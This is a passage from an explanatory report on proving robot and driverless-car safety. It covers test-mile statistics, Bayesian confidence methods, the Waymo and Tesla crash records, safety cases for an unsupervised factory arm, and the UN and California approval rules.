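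Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the formula to road deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving before release. Waymo has since driven almost 275 million miles, but while running a taxi service rather than testing before release.

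The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a record this clean would occur at most one time in 20. It does not mean that the robot has a 95% chance of being within the limit. The limit rises to about 4.7/n after one event and 6.3/n after two, so somebody has to define an event before the counting starts. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports a company claim that would give a limit of one notable incident per 127,000 miles. That limit is hard to use without knowing what Tesla would have considered notable.

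Requiring a run with no events also fails many good robots. A robot with half the permitted event rate would pass only 22% of the time, and a robot would need a rate about 28 times lower than permitted to have a 90% chance of passing. Allowing up to five events in a run three and a half times as long protects the public equally well and raises the chance of passing to 57% for a robot with half the permitted rate. Allowing some events is more suitable for minor collisions than for deaths.

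### Counting what engineers already know

The 3/n formula leaves out everything engineers learned about the robot before it started work. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a probability for every possible accident rate. Nobody can justify so much detail, and when a robot has had no accidents, those details strongly affect the answer.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as being 90% confident that a car causes at most a hundredth as many deaths per mile as human drivers. The method then gives the least favourable result from all the sets of probabilities that fit this belief.

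In this example, the worst case puts the other 10% just above the target rate, because a car that barely misses the target is the hardest to rule out with clean miles. The odds that the car is good enough start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Roughly doubling the odds takes 69 million clean miles instead of 275 million. If the assessor is only 10% confident at the start, the odds have to grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles.

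The starting belief changes the requirement by a factor of seven, which gives the company an incentive to exaggerate that belief. Good grounds for a high starting belief would include a simple, separately verified backup system, or a record of similar systems that turned out well after similar checks. Expert confidence alone is weak evidence. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes two systems that had serious faults even though engineers had verified them at great expense. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

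Conservative inference cannot support a rate better than the one in the starting belief, however many clean miles the car drives. After accidents, it can also require far more miles than the standard method. Zhao and colleagues give an example with 43 deaths, in which showing that a fleet was 20% safer than human drivers took 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion by the standard method. They also warn that assumptions chosen to be cautious about one measure, such as the chance of meeting a target, can be too optimistic about another, such as the expected number of accidents.

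### Letting safe operation justify more operation

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes a circular problem. Only large-scale use can settle how safe a self-driving car is, but a company needs to be confident that the car is safe before deploying it at that scale.

Bishop and colleagues' way round this is to ask a smaller question: how likely is the robot to get through its next period of work without a mishap? Suppose engineers are 82% sure that the factory arm has no design fault that could injure someone. The worst kind of fault to allow for is rare enough to have stayed hidden but common enough to appear soon, which here means one with about an even chance of causing a mishap in any three months. After three clean months, the weight on such a fault falls from 0.18 to 0.09. The chance of another three clean months is then:

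(0.82 + 0.045) / (0.82 + 0.09) = 0.95

The longer the next period is compared with the clean one, the surer the engineers must have been at the start.

| Length of the next period | Initial confidence needed for a 95% chance of no mishap |
|---|---|
| One fifth of the clean period | 50% |
| Half of it | 72% |
| The same | 82% |
| Twice as long | 88% |
| Five times as long | 92% |
| 100 times as long | 95% |

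In the last row, almost all the confidence comes from what the engineers believed beforehand. If they were only 50% sure about the arm, three clean months would justify only about two and a half more weeks.

A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. With 92% initial confidence, a clean year justifies five more years of operation for a fleet of constant size, but only about a year and a half for one that has grown from nothing at a steady rate. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, which cuts the period it can be confident about to 10 months. If it instead adds three a month for the first year, that period stays above 15 months.

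Aviation already builds confidence in a new aircraft type in roughly this staged way, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). About a thousand test flights can support confidence in a small fleet's first six months of service, and the record from those months then supports confidence in the next six. The test flights alone cannot show that the type will fly safely tens of millions of times.

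In a 2022 talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, Koopman objects that relying on clean test miles in this way exposes other road users to undue risk, even when the developer starts out believing the car is probably perfect. He would base each expansion on the safety case instead. The objection is strongest where the initial confidence is hard to justify. The factory arm has tested limits on its speed and force, works in one hall and can stay unchanged for months, so 82% may be reasonable. Bishop and colleagues expect their method to suit machines like this, but to suit road vehicles only during early, small-scale use. A single mishap also removes all the confidence their basic method has built up.

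### The road record so far

Waymo's taxis had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas by the end of June 2026, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The company's detailed figures run through March and cover 220.6 million of those miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
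|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% fewer |

In the June update, the reduction in serious crashes was 95%, or 55 fewer crashes, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

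Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body for American insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers collected reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes on private land and crashes with the automation off. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less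 often than human drivers* (2026) gives the human rate as 4.06 per million, which makes Waymo's 68% lower. Allowing only for chance variation in the 64 crashes, the true reduction could be from about 60% to 76%.

The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the cars crashed 4% more often than human drivers, though they had driven few miles there. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods and different kinds of crash, but they show how much a headline percentage depends on those choices.

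Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* says that Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had nine injuries and four airbag crashes over that distance, according to a Russian news report, *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026). If those estimates are right, the 3/n rule puts Tesla's injury rate at no more than a third of the human rate, and its airbag-crash rate at no more than three quarters of the human rate.

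The estimates may be too high for the driving Tesla actually does. Tesla had filed 43 crash reports in all for its robotaxis. The median speed before the crash was 1 mile an hour and the highest was 29, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*, and none of the crashes happened on a highway. If people driving on the same slow streets would have had three injuries instead of nine, a record of no injuries would be only just enough to show that Tesla's cars were safer.

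### Choosing a fair comparison

Each of these results depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. Critics cited by Infobae make much the same point as Koopman and Widen, that newer cars with automatic emergency braking may explain much of the advantage. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with current traffic shows what difference they make on today's roads. The company lacks the mileage data to compare them with sober, attentive drivers. A study with the insurer Swiss Re compares Waymo's injury and damage claims with those of people driving the newest cars.

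The size of the gap is a better reply. To match Waymo's rate of injury crashes, careful drivers in new cars would have to crash less than a fifth as often as average drivers do. Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which drunkenness was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and tiredness in 2.5%. Removing all of those crashes would roughly halve the total. Newer cars would reduce it further, but probably not by enough to explain a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

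Under-reporting also affects the comparison, because companies must report minor bumps that most people never mention to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to match. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would still be about 73%, instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rate for serious crashes, so its figure for those may understate its advantage.

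When there are few crashes, the result can depend on what counts as a crash. *Tesla's Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers* (Boshouwers) reports an analysis of an earlier period, when Tesla's robotaxis carried safety monitors and had nine crashes in 500,000 miles. The analysis compared this with a human rate of one crash per 200,000 miles, adjusted for unreported crashes. But if only 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough for the police, as in the IIHS sample, it had about two such crashes, and the human rate predicts two or three over the same distance. Since most of the nine crashes may have been trivial, they can't support the headline.

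Easy routes can make a car look safer than it is. Understanding Robots, a newsletter whose author took five nearly flawless rides with Waymo, Zoox and Tesla, points out that people now drive tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes, so a few good rides are weak evidence of safety. The Zoox ride had to end at one of about a dozen destinations the company had picked, and the Tesla had a safety driver. Waymo's comparison adjusts for district but not time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

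Koopman's main objection concerns deaths. He told The New Republic that Waymo would need about a billion miles before anyone could know how its death rate compares with that of human drivers, and that most of its miles so far come from places with good driving conditions. The arithmetic supports his estimate. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would barely show an improvement. In a billion miles they would have about 11, and five or fewer Waymo deaths would be convincing evidence of a lower rate. But a fleet with half the human death rate would have only about a 54% chance of having so few. Waymo has withdrawn a claim that its cars were already reducing deaths.

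Serious injuries partly fill this gap because they are more common than deaths. Waymo's cars had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, which is strong evidence that the cars have fewer such crashes and makes a lower death rate likely too. But the cars might avoid most ordinary serious crashes and still have a rare fault that kills, perhaps in snow, floods or a power cut. Averages like these also didn't reveal the failures in freeway work zones that came to light in 2026. For the city streets where the data was collected, Waymo's record is good evidence that its cars injure fewer people than average human drivers do, but it doesn't yet prove that they kill fewer.

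### From supervised to unsupervised

A robot's record under supervision reflects both the robot and its supervisor. If a worker stopped a robot arm five times in 2,000 hours and nobody got hurt, the arm might have hit someone anywhere from zero to five times without her, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary, and that any reconstruction depends on the model used to produce it.

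If the reconstruction suggests that one of the five stops prevented a collision, the factory should count one event, which raises the upper limit from one collision per 670 hours to one per 420. A fall in the number of interventions is not enough evidence on its own. Zhao and colleagues regard such trends as useful for planning but not as a basis for safety claims, and interventions may also fall because the supervisor has come to trust the arm.

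The logs need to record the type of each error. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, two by braking needlessly and two by missing a danger. If the log recorded only "four failures", the number of missed dangers could be anywhere from zero to four. The upper limit on the rate of missed dangers would be one in 16,700 decisions if there were none and one in about 5,500 if there were four. Salako and Muhammad found that even cautious use of such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

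Tesla was therefore right to leave miles with safety monitors out of its driverless total. The claim that its driving software is seven times as safe as a person rests on 16 billion kilometres of mostly supervised use, so by the same reasoning it is little guide to how safe the software is alone. Miles in which a car relied on remote staff to avoid danger should also count as supervised. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's blog post, says the latest federal crash data include five interventions by remote operators.

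### From one road to another

Waymo's figures are encouraging for companies expanding to new cities. Its rate of injury crashes ranged from 0.57 per million miles in Phoenix to 0.93 in Atlanta, a much narrower range than the human benchmark's 2.03 to 7.25. A company entering a sixth, similar city could reasonably expect a rate near Waymo's range, though it should still check.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how many clean miles a cautious assessor would require in city B from a car that has already driven the 69 million needed in city A. If she is certain that city B is no more dangerous for the car, she requires none. If she is 99% sure, she requires about 19 million, and if she is 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the requirement for city A because she began with strong direct evidence that the car would be safe there, whereas for city B she has only the weaker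 belief that it is probably no more dangerous.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applied a similar method to a car that drives in one city through winter and then summer. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones. Adding more winter scenarios helped less and less.

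The freeway taxi can't count on even that much, because nobody has good grounds for 90% confidence that a freeway is no more dangerous for it than a city street. Waymo's safety advantage may be smaller there, since nearly half of the injury crashes its cars avoided were at intersections, which freeways don't have. In crash types that also happen on freeways, such as rear-end crashes, sideswipes and crashes involving motorcycles, its cars had 111 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 340. That is 67% fewer, still a large advantage but smaller than the overall 82%. For rear-end crashes alone, the reduction was 48%. These crashes all happened at city speeds, so the reductions may differ at freeway speeds.

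Tesla's driverless cars have no highway crashes because they don't use highways. Dividing three by zero miles gives no limit at all.

The taxi company can shorten the work by testing the fallback separately. On a closed track, engineers can disable a sensor or the main steering and see whether the car reaches the shoulder. If it succeeds in all of 300 varied tests, its failure rate is probably below 1%. If the car needs its fallback once in 100,000 miles, it should get stranded in a lane no more than about once in 10 million miles. Showing that directly would take 30 million miles of driving. This works only if the staged faults resemble real ones, and if whatever causes a real fault doesn't also make the fallback harder to carry out. Heavy rain, for example, could blind the main sensors and the backup together.

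### From one software version to the next

Zhao and colleagues' calculation for two cities also applies to two versions of the software, so the new version needs its own 19 million or 170 million clean miles.

Waymo added about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. If it changed its software every six weeks, each version would drive about 23 million miles. A version with no serious crashes in that distance would have a serious-crash rate below 0.13 per million miles, compared with 0.23 for human drivers. So Waymo could just about show that each version was safer than human drivers on this measure, but only by the time it replaced that version. A service with 50 cars would drive too few miles to show this.

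Companies often release an update to a few cars first and extend it to more if nothing goes wrong. Koopman argues that this has the same weakness as relying on test miles without incident, because a small group of cars will rarely encounter the situation that exposes a rare fault. A phased release is still worth doing because it limits how many cars have the fault while the company looks for it, but two weeks without a problem do not prove that the update is safe.

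This is why both draft permissions lapse with any new release. Renewal should be quicker for the arm, because updates can't change its protective stop or speed limits. Existing evidence about those parts still applies, so only the arm's choices need new tests.

### From simulation to reality

By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 10 billion simulated miles, about 500 times its real mileage at the time. Simulation is very good at finding faults, since engineers can stage thousands of near-collisions that would take years to occur on the road. It is weaker evidence of a low accident rate, because the cars encounter only situations that somebody thought to simulate, and simulated people may not behave like real ones.

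Engineers can measure the difference by repeating some simulated trials with the real robot. Suppose the factory arm succeeds in 99% of 10,000 simulated deliveries. The engineers repeat 100 of these, chosen at random, with the real arm in the hall, and it fails in five that the simulated arm completed. The best estimate of its real success rate is then 94%, but the rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 88% to 97%. Another million simulated deliveries wouldn't narrow that range, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 100 real ones.

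### What 50 or 200 trials establish

Researchers usually test a learned robot skill in a few dozen physical trials. Yuan and colleagues, for example, tested their help-seeking robot in 40. The formula that Kalra and Paddock used for miles also works for trials. When some trials fail, the same reasoning gives a wider limit.

| Trials | Failures | Observed success | Lowest success rate not ruled out (95%) |
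|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 100% | 94.2% |
| 50 | 2 | 96% | 87.9% |
| 200 | 0 | 100% | 98.5% |
| 200 | 8 | 96% | 92.9% |

An arm that makes 400 deliveries a shift could succeed in all 50 trials and still fail about 23 times a shift. After 200 perfect trials, it could still fail six times a shift. Whether this is acceptable depends on what a failure involves. Six dropped brackets may be a nuisance, but even one crushed hand in a thousand shifts would be far too many. No practical number of trial deliveries could rule out that rate, so the limits on speed and force have to protect against that kind of harm.

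Small tests also give weak evidence of whether an update has improved a skill. If the old version succeeds in 40 of 50 trials and the new one in 45 of 50, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six even if the two were equally good. With 160 and 180 successes in 200 trials each, it would arise about one time in 200.

The number of trials is misleading if they are all alike. Two hundred deliveries of the same bracket to the same bench show that the arm can do one thing reliably. Spreading the same number over ten benches, twenty to each, with different parts, workers and times of day, gives much more evidence about the hall as a whole, though less about any one bench. The trials must also include a worker who already has enough parts, or an arm with the wrong goal could get a perfect score.

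The engineers must fix the number of trials in advance and report all of them. An arm that succeeds 95% of the time has only an 8% chance of completing 50 trials without a failure. If the engineers restart the 50 trials after each failure, up to ten attempts in all, the chance of at least one perfect run rises to 55%. Adjusting the software between attempts may improve the arm, but then only the trials after the last change count as evidence about the version that will work in the hall.

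## Making the safety case and granting the permit

By now the factory has force measurements, a fitted β, 200 trial deliveries and a calculated failure rate for the arm's protective stop. It still needs a safety case, a written explanation of why this evidence makes it acceptable to remove the supervisor. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The rail, aviation, medical and car industries have since adopted it.

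### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case begins with a claim that could turn out to be false. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. Each step also needs a warrant, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's term for the reason the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a robot arm presses on a force gauge that reads 48 newtons. This reading supports the claim that the arm won't push a worker with more than 60 newtons only if the gauge gives way about as much as a hand does, and if the arm was moving at its highest permitted speed with the heaviest part it carries.

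Someone can challenge either the claim or the reason given for it. If the arm's log contains a push of 90 newtons, the claim is false. If the test used a lighter part than the arm carries at night, the claim may still be true, but the reading doesn't support it. The company can fix a weak reason by repeating the test properly, but a false claim requires changing the robot or narrowing the permission.

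Hawkins advises developers to keep the argument about hazards separate from their reasons for trusting the evidence. For example, they would put the claim that a robot arm stops within half a second in the main argument, and describe the training of the technician who timed it in a supporting document linked to that claim. Developers who mix the two tend to produce a long, rambling case in which the reader can't find what prevents an injury.

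Developers should stop after each level of the argument and look for ways it could fail, instead of leaving that to reviewers at the end. In Hawkins's example, the argument for an insulin pump lists three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. When the developers stop to check this list, they recall that earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, so they add that hazard and a new branch to the argument.

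### A safety case for the night shift

Suppose the factory wants the arm to work from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. with nobody watching it. Some of the day-shift evidence still applies, but at night the aisle is dimmer, the workers are more tired, and the shift leader also covers another hall. The top claim is:

*On its current software release, the arm is acceptably safe to carry parts along one aisle to six benches between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. for three months, with nobody watching it.*

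The draft permission defines "acceptably safe" to mean that the factory has reduced every listed hazard and that no worker faces more risk than when the robot is supervised. Six smaller claims support the top claim, and the last column lists the findings that would defeat each of the six.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The arm can't push or squeeze anyone with more than 60 newtons | Force measurements at every bench with every part | One higher reading, or a part nobody has measured |
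| The arm stops within half a second when someone comes too close | Stopping tests with the heaviest part; failure data showing level d | One slower stop in the weekly test, or a person the scanner misses |
| Anyone the arm traps can get free without help | Trials in which volunteers reach the release with one hand held | One volunteer who can't reach it |
| Misreading a worker's wishes can't injure anyone | Inspection of the software and wiring; trials with wrong goals loaded on purpose | A wrong goal that gets the arm past a limit or into a fire exit |
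| The arm usually reads night workers correctly | β fitted on night workers; tests where the candidate goals predict different actions | Failed predictions for any worker, or repeated corrections that fit no listed goal |
| A safeguard replaces everything the supervisor did for safety | A log of her interventions, each matched to a safeguard | One intervention with no match |

The draft permission fails on the first row before anyone runs a test, because an arm moving at the permitted speed would hit a trapped hand with far more than 60 newtons. Finding this problem while writing the case is much cheaper than finding it after installation.

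The last row is easy to overlook because a good supervisor does jobs nobody has written down, such as pushing a pallet out of the aisle or telling a visiting electrician where to stand. Those jobs stop when she leaves, and the arm's own record won't show that they mattered.

Hawkins gives developers five ways to deal with a challenge, and the night shift offers an example of each.

| Challenge | Response |
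|---|---|
| Dim light might blind the safety scanner | Disprove it: the scanner supplies its own laser light, and it detects people just as far away with the lamps off |
| The arm hits a trapped hand too hard | Change the machine: slow it down or pad it |
| The list of hazards may be incomplete | Give grounds for confidence: night workers, cleaners and maintenance staff helped to write it |
| Boxes may block the release | Add an operating rule: the shift leader checks it at 10 p.m. and signs |
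| Workers may behave differently once the supervisor has gone | Monitor it: count the pushes that the arm can't explain |

### The branch for goal inference

The claim that a misreading can't injure anyone depends on two others. The first is that the physical limits hold whatever goal the arm infers. The second is that separate safeguards, such as the barcode reader and the marked areas around the press and the fire exit, protect against the harms that the limits don't prevent.

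To test the limits, engineers can give the arm goals they know are wrong, for example that workers always want more parts or that a doorway is a good place to wait. If it then makes 300 deliveries without breaking a limit, they have ruled out only failure rates above 1%. The rate could still be 1%, or four failures in a shift of 400 deliveries. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from inspecting the design to show that the arm's estimates cannot alter a speed limit or shrink a protective field. A software update that let them do so would invalidate the safety claim, even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

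The factory still needs to check how well the arm infers what people want. An arm that gets this wrong can overload a bench with parts without hurting anyone, but frustrated workers may look for ways around its safeguards. The engineers should refit β on the night workers, with some trials at four in the morning, and ask each worker afterwards what she wanted. This check gives grounds for expecting that the arm will seldom have to rely on the limits, but it can't replace them.

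Multiplying the failure rates of the two protections is valid only if they fail independently. Suppose one delivery in 50 involves a misreading and the safeguards fail one time in 1,000. Multiplying gives one uncontained misreading in 50,000 deliveries, or one every 125 shifts. But one cause can defeat both protections. A stack of boxes might hide a kneeling worker from both the scanner and the camera that reads her movements. If one misreading in 100 happens that way, the rate is at least one in 5,000 deliveries, or about one every 12 shifts. The safety case therefore needs a separate claim that no single obstruction, power fault or software error can disable both protections, and an assessor should try hard to disprove it.

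### How an assessor tests the case

UL 4600 gives an assessor a list of things to look for but no pass mark, so two companies could follow it faithfully and still accept different levels of risk. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes its prompts as questions of the form "Have you considered this?" *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) explains that UL 4600 covers the vehicle, its infrastructure and the company's processes, including its software tools and safety culture. ISO 5083 adds risk criteria and validation methods for automated driving.

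*Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) proposes a three-stage method for assessing safety cases, which Wagner has applied to several developers of self-driving vehicles. The assessor compares a company's arguments with safety cases that other experts have already reviewed, which exposes missing branches early, and then examines the quality of the evidence in a structured way. One of the reference cases is the open framework that Wagner wrote with Carlan. Comparing a new case with a good template is efficient, but it won't reveal a hazard that the template also omits. A template for cars, for example, has no branch for a worker's unspoken wishes.

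Traceability also means following a single claim down to the raw data. For the arm, the assessor might choose the 60-newton claim, ask for the reading with the steel bracket at bench four, and discover that the technician took it before the factory changed the gripper. She should then work in the other direction, picking a few incidents from the log and checking that each one appears in the case.

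Waymo's published method assesses the credibility of the argument and the credibility of the evidence separately. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) requires the company to claim, for every test method it uses, that the pass criterion is reasonable and that the method credibly shows whether the cars meet it. Evidence must be rigorous and cover the situations in question. For example, one collision-avoidance test compares the car with a model of an alert, unimpaired driver, but only in conflicts that somebody else starts. Other methods have to cover conflicts that the car starts.

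The people who check a safety case can be more or less independent of the company making it. According to Favarò and colleagues, the people who write Waymo's case are separate from those who run the tests. The test owners then check the case for accuracy and another reviewer looks for bias, but all of them work for Waymo. Waymo (2025) reports that it also hired the certification company TÜV SÜD, whose auditors read its policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the way it manages its safety case meets an industry guideline and an international standard. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo follows its own procedures, but much weaker evidence that its conclusions are right, because it concerned the process for making the case.

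An assessor should spend much of her time trying to prove the case wrong. She can ask the engineers for abandoned test runs, interview night workers without their manager, and walk into the aisle from an unexpected direction. The factory can also measure how thorough she is by planting errors in the case. If she finds 8 of 10 planted errors and 12 real ones, the case probably contained about 15 real errors, of which about three remain. This estimate assumes that the real errors are no harder to find than the planted ones, but the worst of them may well be harder.

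Some researchers would go further and calculate a numerical confidence for the whole argument. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any such technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of these techniques usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment. A calculated 97% confidence in the night-shift case would mostly reflect the numbers somebody chose to put in.

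### When a safety case becomes advocacy

In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". The people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had a long service record, and had set out to document its safety.

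Critics and defenders of safety cases read Haddon-Cave's report differently. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the report found that the use of safety cases was a major contributor to the accident, through a culture that put paperwork ahead of real safety. Hawkins points to Haddon-Cave's finding that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have saved the aircraft. That finding suggests the fault lay in how people did the work. But a method that fails badly when ordinary people use it still needs safeguards against poor work, especially when a company has already bought the robots and promised the savings.

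The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues that the safety case format encourages confirmation bias, because people start from the claim that the system is safe and then look for support. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research that found this bias extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to keep out. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, reject some other objections but accept this one as credible.

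Several safeguards address it. Hawkins keeps a record of every challenge and how the developers dealt with it, so a later reader can see which doubts they took seriously. Waymo writes its case as tables with a column for limitations and another for counter-arguments, where the writers must describe the alternatives and say why they rejected them. Wagner and Carlan attach safety performance indicators to the claims. These are measurements that show that a claim may be false once the robot is working. For the arm, a slow stop in the weekly test would be an early indicator and an injury would be a late one.

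The indicators are probably the best of these protections if the company sets them before it sees any results. Anyone can write a weak counter-argument and rebut it, but a manager who has signed a statement that one push above 60 newtons defeats the case will find it harder to dismiss such a push. The indicators still work only if somebody has thought of the right thing to measure. A well-written case also doesn't prove much by itself, as Favarò and colleagues acknowledge, because a system can be better or worse than the arguments for it.

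### From the case to a decision

The person who approves the robot should not be the one who gains most from its approval. In the factory, that rules out the production manager whose budget pays for the supervisor. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo decides on a new release. The owner of each test method reports on the release, a committee of senior staff drafts a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board approves the targets before each round of evaluation, which makes it harder to lower a target after the cars have missed it.

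Waymo uses twelve criteria, including predicted collision rates, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, cybersecurity, and unresolved software bugs. One criterion that matters particularly to the freeway taxi sets target rates for improper stops and for strandings, including those near high-speed routes. A company that used it would have to predict how often a car with the goal "stop whenever in doubt" would stop in front of fast traffic.

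Waymo's committee weighs the criteria together and gives none formal priority, though a single event has blocked a release. Koopman's rule, that a vehicle must meet every constraint, leaves less room for excusing a weak result because of a strong one. His rule is safer for a hazard that can kill, such as failing to reach the shoulder, but judgement seems reasonable for something like the length of minor delays. Outsiders can't tell how strict Waymo is in practice, because Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets.

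When Waymo's board approves a release, it also decides which weather and roads to include, how many miles the fleet may drive, how to divide those miles among cities and how quickly to extend the release to more cars. The factory could likewise approve the night shift for two benches and 100 deliveries a night at first. This would limit the harm from a mistake in the safety case, but evidence would also accumulate more slowly.

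### The UN rules for automated driving

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where most large car markets agree on vehicle rules. On 24 June 2026 it adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules take two forms because countries approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 (UNECE, 2026) is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other form is a global technical regulation, which each country puts into effect through its own process. This suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

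The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and reducing risks throughout the product's life. The manufacturer must also test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that the simulation must meet strict credibility criteria and that each car must record safety data. The manufacturer then presents a safety case. After approval, it monitors the cars in service and reports what it finds.

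According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the rules lack explicit performance metrics. This makes sense for a technology that keeps changing, since a fixed list of test manoeuvres would encourage companies to train for the list. However, it means that a great deal depends on the authority that reads the case.

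Countries that apply the type-approval rules accept one another's approvals. In reply to a question from Switzerland, the United Kingdom said that a requirement on the competence of approval authorities applies only to the authority granting an approval. One well-staffed authority can therefore serve many countries, but a lenient one could let a weak safety case through for all of them. Common guidance on interpreting the rules should reduce that risk, but it is still a draft. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest adoption date. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls the rules the beginning of a framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

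### California's stages

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants permission in three steps: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Each testing stage requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (28 April 2026). Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* puts the requirement for low-speed vehicles at 10,000 miles.

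A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour could drive 50,000 miles in 20 hours, so meeting the threshold mainly shows that a company can run its cars on public roads without obvious trouble. No other state sets a mileage threshold like this. The safety case is the more demanding addition. The applicant must submit a comprehensive description of it, and the DMV may consult outside experts during its review. How thorough the review is will depend on how often the DMV consults them and how much of the underlying evidence they see.

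A taxi service needs a second approval, from the state's Public Utilities Commission. In one filing with the commission, Waymo included a November 2025 DMV letter approving an amendment to its deployment permission and a map of the approved area. A company adding freeways to an existing city service would presumably have to satisfy both agencies.

A bill that was before Congress in April would weaken the states' role. Sidley reports that it would stop them from restricting automated driving systems whose manufacturer has developed a safety case. If nobody independent had to accept the case, a manufacturer could meet this condition with the kind of document that Haddon-Cave condemned.

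### Factories and the EU Machinery Regulation

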